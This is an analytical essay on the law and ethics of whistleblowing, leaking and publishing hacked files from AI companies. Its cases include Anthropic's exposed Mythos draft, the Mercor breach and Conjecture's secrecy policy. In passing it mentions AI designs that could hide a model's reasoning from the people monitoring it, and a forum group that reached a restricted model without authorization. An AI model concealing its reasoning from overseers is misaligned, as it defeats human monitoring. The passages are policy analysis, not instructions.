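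The case is harder if the AI Office investigates and decides that the company did nothing wrong. A reasoned decision to close the investigation may count as appropriate action, and then she would have to accept it or find another ground for going public. The directive handles this better than *A Right to Warn* did, because an authority outside the company has at least examined the evidence. If she works in San Francisco, the directive probably wouldn't help her, since the laws implementing it do not normally govern American employment.

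Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, left the EU without adopting the directive. Its own statute, which dates from 1998, covers danger to anyone's health or safety even when no law is broken. A worker may go to the press if she reasonably believes the information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, and has already told her employer or has good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up. A tribunal must also find that going to the press was reasonable.

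### Halet v. Luxembourg

Workers in 46 countries can also invoke Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, had to decide whether Article 10 protected Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC. He had given a journalist sixteen documents, mostly tax returns, about the tax affairs of PwC's multinational clients. The tax practices were legal. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000.

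The court weighed six criteria that it had first set out in a Moldovan case in 2008:

1. whether he had other effective channels for the disclosure
2. the public interest in the information
3. whether the information was authentic
4. the harm that the disclosure caused
5. whether he acted in good faith
6. how severe the penalty was

The judges found, by twelve votes to five, that Luxembourg had violated his rights. They accepted that the leak harmed PwC and its clients, but thought the public interest in how multinationals pay tax outweighed the harm. They also held that the public interest can cover conduct that is legal but reprehensible, or that raises serious public debate. This matters for AI because many of the dangers that worry researchers involve no illegal conduct.

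If the engineer worked in Europe, most of the criteria would favor her. The memo is authentic, the public has a strong interest in it, she had no selfish motive, and dismissal is a severe penalty. The harm to the company is mostly embarrassment, provided the newspaper leaves out the names of junior staff.

Her case would be weakest on whether she could have used other channels. The judges excused Halet for going straight to a journalist partly because he was exposing PwC's normal, lawful business, which his managers had no reason to correct. But skipping a test departs from the company's own policy, and the board might well correct it if told. An employee who objected to the whole race to build superintelligence could claim Halet's excuse more easily, but would have trouble producing a document as clear as the memo.

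Article 10 binds governments, not companies, so she would have to argue that her country's courts had failed to protect her. This process is also slow. Halet passed on his documents in 2012 and won more than ten years later.

| Law | She tells only the reporter | She tells a regulator, waits months without result, then tells the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| California, including SB 53 | Not protected | Protected only for telling the regulator |
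| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | Not protected | Protected only for telling the regulator |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, at a listed company | Not protected | Protected only for telling the regulator, and only if she suspects shareholder fraud |
| EU directive | Protected if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to the authority looks unsafe or hopeless | Protected |
| British statute | Protected in some cases, such as a likely cover-up | Probably protected, if going to the press was reasonable |
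| Article 10 | Depends on the six criteria | Probably protected |

### Protection as cover for leaking secrets

Gitau and colleagues propose adding a rule like Europe's to Grassley's bill. It would protect workers who go public after an official report brings no adequate action within a reasonable period. It would also protect workers who reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and serious, or that an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover disclosing classified information, which can be a crime under the Espionage Act.

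They argue that American workers must now either stay within official channels that may not work or go public and lose all protection. A right to go public could also substitute for heavier regulation, because companies could develop their products freely as long as staff could raise the alarm. It would give managers a reason to answer complaints promptly, since an unanswered one could end up in a newspaper. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a much weaker incentive, because that is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

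The companies worry that staff would abuse such a law. Transformer, which favours stronger protections, says executives are right to fear letting employees release trade secrets at will and call it whistleblowing. An engineer who expects to be dismissed for poor work could give a reporter some technical documents, describe a danger and dare the company to fire her. Most of these laws protect a reasonable belief, so the company could also be harmed by an employee's honest mistakes. That harm is harder to undo than a wrongful dismissal, because a published secret can't be made confidential again.

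This worry applies more to the American proposal than to the directive. Under the directive, an employee who fears only that her managers would retaliate must still go to a public authority before the press. The proposal refers to reporting "through internal or external channels", and a judge could read that as letting her skip the authority whenever she distrusts her managers. Almost anyone at a company that has fired researchers over alleged leaks could claim such distrust. The proposal could largely prevent this by requiring her to try the authority first, unless the danger is imminent or she has good reason to distrust the authority too.

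Congress could also copy the directive's condition that the disclosure be necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. The memo about the skipped test would easily meet this condition, while the model's weights almost never would. A flat exclusion for technical information would be simpler and reassure companies more, but it would sometimes deny protection to the warning itself. If a company adopted a design that hides a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it, as Korbak, Balesni and Wang feared OpenAI might, an employee could hardly explain the danger without describing the design.

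## Anthropic's exposed files, 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left almost 3,000 unpublished files open on the internet. Whistleblower laws protect workers who decide to disclose something, but no worker had decided to disclose these files. Since the exposure involved no breach of confidentiality by an employee and no hacking, the ethical decisions fell to the people who found the files and the magazine that reported on them.

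### What Fortune printed

Anthropic ran its blog on a publishing system that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the company appeared to have forgotten to do this for some documents. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately, and Fortune asked Pauwels to assess it. The magazine told Anthropic on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed off the files. Fortune published two articles explaining the faulty setting late that evening, when the explanation could no longer help anyone reach the files.

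Most of the files were unused images, banners and logos. The most important was a draft blog post about a new model, Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described Mythos as the most powerful model Anthropic had ever developed and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft warned that more such models were coming and would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic therefore planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their code.

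The company confirmed that it was testing the model and blamed the exposure on "human error". It described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture.

Fortune did not explain what it had held back, but its articles show some of its choices. It quoted the draft without posting the archive. It mentioned an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave but did not name the employee, who was entitled to privacy no matter whose mistake had exposed the files. It also reported that Anthropic was planning a retreat for European chief executives at a manor in the English countryside, but left out the manor's name. Reporting the retreat was the hardest of these choices to justify, because it told readers about how Anthropic sells its products and not about any danger.

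Because nobody had stolen the files, Fortune did not have to consider a publisher's liability for stolen material. Reading files that a company has left open is legally safer than breaking in, though the law is not completely settled. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the main American anti-hacking law probably does not apply to collecting data from websites open to everyone. But prosecutors had earlier won a conviction over email addresses that AT&T's servers sent to anyone who made the right request. The appeals court in *United States v. Auernheimer* (2014) overturned it only because prosecutors had tried the defendant in the wrong state.

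### Twelve days early

The public would have heard about Mythos soon anyway. The draft already had headings and a publication date, and customers were testing the model. Anthropic announced it in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April, twelve days after Fortune's articles. By then some partner companies had been using it for several weeks. According to Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had also been warning US officials for at least a month.

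The official announcement contained much more than Fortune had reported from the draft. Anthropic revealed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and named the companies that would use it for defence. The leaked draft was unreleased publicity, which makes it weaker evidence than a private memo. A company announcing a product may have a reason to exaggerate its dangers, while an executive who admits them in private has no obvious reason to do so. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman later called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

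Investors sold cybersecurity stocks the day after Fortune's articles. A fund that tracks the sector fell 4.5% to its lowest close since November 2023, according to Bloomberg figures in VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing a more powerful*. Financial Express' *What is Anthropic Claude Mythos?* puts the combined loss at four companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, at about $14.5 billion. Some professionals thought the fall made no sense. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova quote a fund manager, Joe Taigai, who asked why a worse threat should hurt the companies best able to fight it. His funds owned shares in several of them, but he had a point. On 7 April, Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among its partners, which investors could not have learned from Fortune.

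The official announcement caused another fall in cybersecurity and software shares, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. Some of the loss that followed the leak would therefore probably have happened anyway, but later.

The exposure also brought the public debate forward. Within three days Axios was quoting the draft. An expert told CNN, in a story that Egypt Independent republished, that rival American models would soon pose similar threats and that open Chinese models would follow a few months later. But the more useful arguments came in April, when outsiders had technical details to examine. The security firm AISLE found that free models could detect several of the same flaws if researchers gave them the right section of code. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the most striking thing was how much everyone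 depended on a few companies "who aren't accountable to the public".

Overall, the exposure seems to have done a little good. The public learned almost two weeks early that a private company was deciding who could use a powerful hacking tool. Software engineers learned that they should hurry to fix flaws in their software, though the draft's warning didn't identify any particular flaw.

### Outsiders reach Mythos

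Anthropic restricted Mythos so that defenders could use it before attackers did. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. They backed up their claim with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

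One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group also relied partly on information about Anthropic's practices from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that helps AI developers train their models. The group reportedly used Mythos only for harmless tasks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also speculated that China must already have broken in.

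The reports don't connect the group to the files that Fortune found, and it is hard to tell how much the Mercor information mattered, since having a contractor in the group must have helped. But if the Mercor information helped at all, one company's breach weakened another company's protection for a model that both Anthropic and its critics considered dangerous. Someone searching the Mercor files for evidence of recklessness would probably have thought this information too dull to remove. A campaigner who posted a whole archive to make AI safer, as Samuel Shadrach proposed, would have included it.

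### The warning and the weapon

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The Mythos draft and the Mercor information were both confidential material about Anthropic, but the draft was useful to the public, while the Mercor information was mainly useful to people seeking unauthorized access. A single archive often contains both kinds of material.

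The clearest example comes from outside AI. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. The public had good reason to know that the agency was keeping flaws in common software secret instead of getting them fixed. But the group released working code, and in 2017 other people used some of it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history. WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. An article about the agency's practice would have informed citizens just as well without giving criminals usable code.

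| Material | Value to the public | Value to an attacker or rival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft post | A company's own warning about its model | Knowledge that the model exists and is worth stealing |
| Information from the Mercor breach | Very little | Help in reaching a restricted model |
| The security agency's tools | Proof that the agency hoarded flaws | Working code for attacks |
| Model weights | Independent testing | A permanent copy they can alter |

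The last row describes the 2023 leak of Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta had shared the model with approved researchers, and within a week one of them posted it publicly, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #4* recounts. Meta could not retrieve the copies. What the forum members who reached Mythos did seems much easier to reverse. Nobody reported that they had copied the weights, and a company can cut off access to a model on its own computers. LLaMA's release did no obvious catastrophic harm, and Meta published its successor openly a few months later. But LLaMA was far weaker than Mythos, so its leak is poor evidence that the next leak would be harmless.

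### Conjecture's case for secrecy

Some companies keep secrets partly because they think publishing them would make AI more dangerous. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published its internal policy on such secrets. The company worries about disclosing anything that would help careless developers build more capable AI sooner. This includes code that trains models faster, but also the fact that Conjecture has used, or is merely interested in, a technique from a published paper, because disclosing that would draw attention to the technique.

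The policy limits each secret to a written list of people because "trust does not scale". If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is still only 74%. The same calculation supports Lindner's view of Mythos. If 3,000 people at the approved companies had access and each was 99.9% reliable, the chance that none of them would let an outsider in was about 5%.

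Everyone working on a secret project, and a coordinator, must agree before it can be made private and shared with wider groups. All members of a private project must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve, before it can be published. This is a strict version of the rule that several people must agree before a leak.

A company can call anything embarrassing a hazard. Conjecture anticipated this objection and wrote that its policy covers "infohazards, not PR hazards, reputational hazards, etc." But the policy's coordinator is the company's own chief executive, outsiders vote only on whether to publish a project, and nobody independent checks whether the information should have been secret. Conjecture also tells staff to discuss secret projects aloud instead of in writing where possible, which prevents accidental leaks but leaves investigators few records.

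A useful test is to ask how publication would cause harm. The company may have a real safety reason for secrecy if the harm depends on an attacker or a rival using the information, but not if the only harm is that people would think less of the company. OpenAI failed this test when it did not tell the public about the 2023 break-in to its messaging system, since it could have announced the break-in without describing how the hacker did it.

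The memo about the skipped safety test contains information from both categories. The admission that nobody ran the test is merely embarrassing, but a later paragraph explaining which dangerous requests the model's safeguards probably miss would help an attacker. A company could use that paragraph as a reason to hide the whole memo.

### Publish the finding, withhold the detail

A publisher can instead print the memo's admission and leave out the paragraph on safeguards. Computer security researchers have worked this way for decades. They warn the owner of a flawed system and withhold the details until the owner has had time to fix it. Fortune followed roughly this practice. Having an outside expert read the files helped, because a reporter may not recognise which technical facts are dangerous.

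Anthropic treated the flaws that Mythos found in a similar way. It reported flaws to the software's maintainers and published technical details only for some that the maintainers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the withheld text. Nobody can realistically reconstruct the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can check that it matches. A newspaper could do the same with pages it withholds, to show later that it had not altered them, though the hash would not prove that the pages were genuine.

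The practice works best when the owner can remove the danger, as Anthropic could by closing public access to its files within hours. Nobody can patch a recipe for a pathogen or a faster way to train models, so a publisher may have to withhold such details indefinitely. Even an available fix may not be enough. Microsoft had released one for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

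Warning the owner also carries risks. While a company will correct an innocent mistake, one that is hiding something may use the time to destroy evidence, ask a judge to stop publication or look for the source. Fortune's warning put no source inside Anthropic at risk, because there wasn't one. But the engineer with the memo could lose her job as soon as the newspaper called. In a case like hers, the publisher should at least have secure copies and tell her before it contacts the company, or give the company less notice.

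Sometimes the details a newspaper leaves out are the evidence for its claim. If it reports that a model can hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it but omits the test results, skeptical readers have to take the newspaper's word for it. Showing the full evidence to a few independent experts would help, but readers would then have to trust the experts.

In other cases, the finding itself is hazardous to disclose. Under Conjecture's policy, even a sentence revealing which known technique a company uses could help competitors, and it contains no detail that could be removed to make it safe. But the hazard may not last long. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals, so a secret about the model's existence would have had very little value by then.

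Details that look harmless separately can also become dangerous when combined, as may have happened with the Mercor information. An editor can't check every file against every earlier breach, and AI can search huge archives for patterns that a person would miss. Publishing a few relevant pages is therefore much safer than publishing an archive with the obviously dangerous parts removed.

One careful publisher cannot stop others from publishing. At least two people had found Anthropic's files independently, and someone else may have copied them before Fortune called. If an archive is already circulating, leaving a detail out of a newspaper won't keep it from a determined attacker, but it may still keep it from thousands of less determined ones.

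## Files stolen by hackers

Anthropic left its files open by mistake, but hackers have also taken files that AI companies had tried to protect. They broke into OpenAI in 2023 and into Mistral, a French developer, in 2026. No hacker is known to have stolen files from an AI developer for the sake of safety. Evidence about how a public-spirited hack might turn out has to come from hacks of other targets, including election campaigns, a spyware maker and an FBI office.

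### OpenAI, Mistral and a false hacktivist

A hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from staff discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. According to the New York Times report in The Star, executives kept the theft from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The story came out in July 2024, and ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) noted that OpenAI had still not confirmed it.

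The hacker is not known to have published anything. The public learned of the theft from two people who leaked it anonymously to the Times. They revealed that OpenAI's security had failed without disclosing the stolen designs.

In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in software that many developers use, then advertised about 450 stolen Mistral code repositories for $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group invited Mistral to bid and threatened to release everything for free if nobody bought it within a week. Mistral confirmed a breach but said it had not affected its core code, user data or research systems. It is unclear whether anyone paid or whether the group carried out its threat.

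TeamPCP almost certainly wanted money. MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues hacking groups, records that the group has used ransomware and announced partnerships with ransomware gangs. The file names in Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* include one about evaluating chatbot security, which might interest a safety campaigner, and one that seems to concern a tender from the drug company Pfizer, which would contain nothing about danger. The low price suggests that the group had nothing as valuable as a leading model's weights.

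The closest example of an AI-related theft committed for a stated cause is the hack of Disney. In July 2024, a group called NullBulge published 1.1 terabytes of the company's internal messages and files. Red Sky Alliance's *Disney Thief Pleaded Guilty* reports that the group claimed to be protecting artists' rights and fair pay. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer* (2025), the supposedly Russian group was a 25-year-old Californian. He had hidden malware in a free program for making AI art, which gave him access to a Disney employee's computer and, through it, to the company's files. When the employee did not respond to his threats, he published the files along with the employee's bank and medical details. MyNewsLA reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 months. Yona's *Man Pleads Guilty To Disney Slack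 Hack Attack* describes his motives as unclear.

### What the intruder risks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by going beyond the access one has. It covers at least every computer connected to the internet. A first offence can bring up to five years in prison if the hacker wanted to make money, was furthering another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000. An AI company's code would easily be worth more than that. Repeat offenders face up to ten years, and victims can sue.

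The act makes no exception for hackers who meant to serve the public. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy covers testing a system for flaws so that someone can fix them, and it does not protect a person who takes memos.

A hacker might instead plead necessity, the defence that the crime prevented a greater harm. Protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador tried this in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). The federal appeals court that covers California rejected the defence, partly because the disruption could not itself stop the harm in El Salvador. Publishing a company's files would not itself stop dangerous AI either, since somebody else would have to act on them.

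In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considerably narrowed how the act applies to insiders. Some courts had applied it to employees who looked up information for a forbidden purpose. Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used his own password to search a licence plate database in return for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. The justices threw out his conviction by six votes to three. They held that liability depends on whether the "gates" are up or down, meaning that someone breaks this law by getting into a closed folder, but not by opening a folder they may access for a bad reason.

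The engineer who copies the memo about the skipped safety test from a folder open to her therefore probably does not violate this act, even if she plans to give the memo to a reporter. She would violate it if she borrowed a colleague's password to reach the memo. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* points out that the justices left open whether a company can restrict access with a written rule or only with a technical barrier such as a password.

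*Van Buren* also changed less in San Francisco than in Georgia. The federal appeals court that covers California had already adopted a similar reading in 2012, and California's own computer crime law forbids knowingly taking or copying data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the same court held that the state law covers people who log in with a valid password and then misuse what they find, so the engineer could still face a state charge.

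Other countries' laws are no more lenient toward hackers. French law allows up to five years in prison for fraudulently extracting data from a computer system, keeping that data, or passing it on. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no public interest defence. Even the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which lets some workers go to the press, does not excuse a worker who obtained the information by committing a separate crime such as hacking.

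### What the publisher risks

American law treats a publisher who had no part in the theft very differently from the thief. The leading case began during a pay dispute in Pennsylvania in 1993, when an unknown person illegally recorded a mobile phone call between a teachers' union's president and its chief negotiator, Gloria Bartnicki. FIRE's *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a free speech organisation's summary of the case, quotes the president as saying that if the school board would not offer more, the union would have to go to board members' homes "to blow off their front porches". Someone left the tape in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who passed it to a radio host, Fredrick Vopper. Vopper played it on air, and the two union officials sued under a law that forbids disclosing illegally intercepted calls.

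In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against two people who had sued broadcasters for airing an illegal recording of their phone call. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the First Amendment protected the broadcasters despite a stranger's crime, because they had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had aired something of public concern. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that received an AI developer's memo about a skipped test from an unknown hacker would have a strong defence.

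The ruling has limits that matter for AI. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), Stevens did not count trade secrets or "domestic gossip" as matters of public concern, so a website that posted stolen model code could not rely on the ruling. Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the case was close. Breyer stressed that the call had raised a threat of physical harm. A memo showing that a company never checked whether its model would help someone make a pathogen also concerns physical harm, though a less immediate one. Dorf (2001), in *The Supreme Court’s Cell Phone Decision*, warned that the press's victory might be short-lived because the justices had reached it by balancing competing interests, which a later court could weigh differently.

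A publisher loses protection by getting involved in the theft. A Dallas television station reported on a school official whose neighbour was recording his phone calls. In *Peavy v. WFAA-TV* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed the official's claims over the recordings to go ahead, partly because a reporter had advised the neighbour on how to record the calls. In Britain, the News of the World paid a private investigator who hacked into people's voicemail. A London jury convicted one of the newspaper's former editors of conspiracy in 2014, and he received 18 months in prison.

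Asking for files that have already been stolen is legally safer than asking hackers to steal them. The Democratic National Committee sued Russia, WikiLeaks and others over its stolen emails, and in 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims against WikiLeaks. He held that a publisher may request documents it knows to be stolen, provided it did not take part in stealing them. An outlet that tells hackers which company to break into could be punished for the break-in, because American law treats someone who induces or helps a federal crime as if they had committed it. The bounties and funding that Samuel Shadrach proposed for hackers would also count as inducing or helping.

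Paying for stolen files is riskier than asking for them, even after the theft. The federal crime of trade secret theft also covers anyone who knowingly buys a stolen secret for economic benefit. A rival developer that gave TeamPCP $25,000 for useful code would fit that description. A newspaper that paid for the memo about the skipped test probably would not, since the memo is unlikely to be a trade secret. But if the newspaper promised the money before the break-in, prosecutors could argue that it had commissioned the crime.

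### The campaign files of 2016 and 2024

The law leaves newsrooms a good deal of freedom to decide, and American editors used it in opposite ways in two recent elections.

In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. WikiLeaks published the committee's emails in July and Podesta's in the month before the election, and the major news organisations based many stories on them. There was a good case that the emails were newsworthy. Party officials who were supposed to be neutral had disparaged Clinton's rival Bernie Sanders, and the party's chair resigned. Podesta's emails contained excerpts from paid speeches to banks that Clinton had declined to release. Dean Baquet, then executive editor of the New York Times, defended using stolen material, saying the paper had to report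 what it could about important people and events. That December, his reporters wrote that every major publication, including theirs, had become "a de facto instrument of Russian intelligence".

In July 2024 someone using the name Robert began sending Politico internal files from Donald Trump's campaign. The Times and the Washington Post received files too. The files included a 271-page report that the campaign had commissioned on JD Vance, its eventual candidate for vice president. All three outlets reported the apparent hack, but none published the Vance report. American prosecutors later charged three Iranians with the theft.

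Politico's spokesman said that the origin of the documents was more newsworthy than anything in them. Matt Murray, the Post's executive editor, told the Associated Press that newsrooms had paused to consider who was leaking the material, what the hacker might want, and whether it was truly newsworthy. In September the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the report anyway, because he thought voters had a strong interest in it. Most of its contents came from public sources.

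Doubts about authenticity do not explain the difference, because Politico had confirmed that the Vance report was genuine and outsiders could check the cryptographic signatures on many of Podesta's emails. The thief's motive does not explain much either, at least in the final month of the 2016 campaign. American officials publicly blamed Russia for the hacking on 7 October 2016, the day WikiLeaks began releasing Podesta's emails, but the coverage continued for weeks.

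Two other differences probably mattered more. The 2024 files were duller and not yet public, so an editor who declined to print them could keep them from readers. In 2016 anyone could read the emails on WikiLeaks, and a newspaper that ignored them would only have left others to interpret them. Editors had also spent eight years hearing that their coverage of those emails had helped Russia. Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica thought they had overlearned that lesson. He argued that once a newsroom knows material is accurate, the material's news value should count for more than its source, and that the report might have shown which of Vance's past statements worried the campaign most.

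Eisinger is right that a bad motive does not make a document false or unimportant. The people at risk from the model need to know about the skipped test whether an engineer sent the memo to a newspaper or a foreign intelligence service stole it and sent it. But the motive affects which documents the newspaper receives. A Chinese service might send the worst memos from American developers and nothing from Chinese ones, and readers could wrongly conclude that only the Americans cut corners. The newspaper should say who probably stole the files and what it has not seen, and check them more carefully than it would an insider's. In 2017 hackers published files from Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign two days before the final vote, and the campaign said the hackers had mixed forgeries with the real files.

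### Hacking as civil disobedience

Some break-ins have benefited the public. In 1971 eight people burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers and members of Congress. The documents showed that the bureau was spying on anti-war and civil rights groups, and one of them led journalists to COINTELPRO, a secret programme for disrupting political movements. The FBI never caught the burglars, and several came forward only in 2014.

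In 2015, a hacker known as Phineas Fisher stole and published files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included an invoice to Sudan's intelligence service. United Nations investigators had been questioning the company about its dealings with Sudan. The files also included working code for attacking ordinary computers, and criminals were using some of it within days.

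Defenders of such acts often call them civil disobedience. The philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. He also expected those who commit it to accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. The burglars and Fisher were non-violent and seem to have been sincere, but they hid, so they do not fit the definition. Jeremy Hammond, who hacked the intelligence firm Stratfor in 2011, called his actions civil disobedience when a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, but he had admitted to them only after the FBI caught him.

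A defender can reply that Rawls asks too much. People who sit down in a road usually risk a fine or a short stay in jail, while a hacker may face ten years in prison, and few people would expose wrongdoing if they had to accept that punishment. The philosopher Candice Delmas offers a better reply in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), arguing that some covert lawbreaking can be justified even though it is not civil, so defenders need not stretch the definition of civil disobedience to include it. This seems right about the Media burglars, since few of their admirers would think less of them for wearing gloves and keeping quiet.

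But openness also lets other people find out who the lawbreaker is and what they want, whereas a hidden hacker can claim any motive. "Guccifer 2.0", who distributed some of the Democrats' files in 2016, claimed to be a lone Romanian, but American prosecutors later identified the persona as the work of Russian intelligence officers. NullBulge claimed to be defending artists. If an anonymous group published an AI company's files in the name of safety, the public could not easily tell whether the files came from worried researchers, a rival company or a foreign government that wanted its competitors to slow down.

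The hacker's choice of target is a more serious problem than the hiding. An engineer who leaks the memo about the skipped test has read it and knows that it shows something wrong, while a hacker has to break in to find out. Suppose ten groups break into ten AI companies on suspicion, and one finds such a memo. The other nine have exposed the private information of staff and customers for nothing, and may have left copies of dangerous code on badly protected computers. People remember the Media burglary because the burglars found something, which makes break-ins on suspicion look more successful than they are.

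Police in a democracy need a warrant for a search like this, so they have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a particular crime, but a hacker acts without persuading anyone. Some intrusions come closer to meeting that standard. In Britain, a Sky News journalist hacked into the emails of a man who had faked his death in a canoe, and the channel passed the evidence to the police. Prosecutors decided not to charge the journalist. He had suspected a specific crime, and his editors had approved the intrusion. A hacker who only believes that AI companies are reckless has no such reason to search one company's files rather than another's.

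Defenders of hacking could answer that no judge would grant a warrant to look for dangers that are still legal. This argument was strong for the Media burglars, because in 1971 hardly anyone outside the FBI supervised it. AI companies in 2026 also escape much outside supervision, but thousands of their employees can read the files without breaking in, and several have already spoken up. A hack is hard to justify as a last resort while those employees can still warn the public with far less harm to bystanders.

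### Paying the thief in publicity

A newspaper that receives stolen files did not choose the target or break in. The argument for publishing is that ignoring the files would not undo the theft, and that the danger they reveal matters more than how the source got them. A burglar who finds a kidnapped child in a cellar should tell the police, and the police should listen even though he broke in. American courts have long followed similar logic. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let the government use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft.

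Critics answer that this argument ignores the thefts that publication may encourage. A family that pays a ransom may save one hostage, but it also shows kidnappers that kidnapping is profitable. Publicity can reward hackers in the same way, and a publisher who knows this shares some responsibility for later thefts. The dissenters in *Bartnicki* argued similarly that forbidding people to disclose intercepted calls would dry up the market for them. Stevens doubted this because he saw little evidence that punishing an innocent publisher would stop an unidentified eavesdropper.

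His doubt is reasonable for a neighbour with a radio scanner, who may be acting out of curiosity or spite, but less so for the hackers of 2016, who stole the emails to influence voters and needed people to read them. A campaigner who hacks an AI company to turn the public against it also needs readers. Refusing to publish would deprive such hackers of much of their reward, though one newspaper's refusal achieves little if its competitors print the files.

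The argument from complicity is a stronger objection to publishing everything hackers steal than to publishing a selection. Newspapers that print whatever embarrasses a company encourage hackers to steal embarrassing material. Thieves have less to gain from private messages and office gossip if newspapers print only evidence of serious danger. This policy still carries a real risk that some people will break in to look for such evidence. That risk is probably worth taking to publish a memo showing that a company released a model without testing whether it could help kill thousands of people, but it would not be worth taking to publish an executive's rude remarks about a competitor.

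A newspaper should need a much better reason to use files from an extortionist than to use the same files from an engineer. TeamPCP threatened to release Mistral's code for free in order to get money, and such threats work better when victims expect journalists to go through the files. Fortune (2026) reported that the theft from the AI supplier Mercor might be an early sign of a wave of extortion. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from the company. A newspaper that searched each new release for minor stories would help the gangs frighten the next victim into paying, and the money would fund more break-ins.

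## Private people in published archives: the Sony Pictures emails

A company's stolen archive can contain private details of people who had no part in any wrongdoing by the company. In November 2014, hackers calling themselves Guardians of Peace broke into Sony Pictures Entertainment, a Hollywood studio, and began posting its files online. The US government blamed North Korea, which it said wanted to stop the release of *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate the country's leader. Most of the people in the files had nothing to do with the film.

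### Thirty-eight million files

Nine former employees sued the studio, and their *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2015) describes the leaked files. It gives only their side, though much of the detail comes from reporters and security researchers who had examined the files. The hackers posted an estimated 38 million files, which contained more than 47,000 Social Security numbers. About 15,200 of these belonged to current or former staff, some of whom had last worked for the studio in 1955. One spreadsheet listed the salaries and birth dates of more than 6,800 employees, and another gave the studio's reasons for dismissing people.

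The medical files were worse. A human resources memo named an employee's child and described the child's diagnosis and treatment. A spreadsheet listed the health conditions of 34 employees, spouses and children, including cancer and kidney failure. It left out their names but included their birth dates, so a reader could use the salary list to identify some of the employees. On 5 December, many staff received an email that told them to sign a statement against the company and warned that otherwise "not only you but your family will be in danger".

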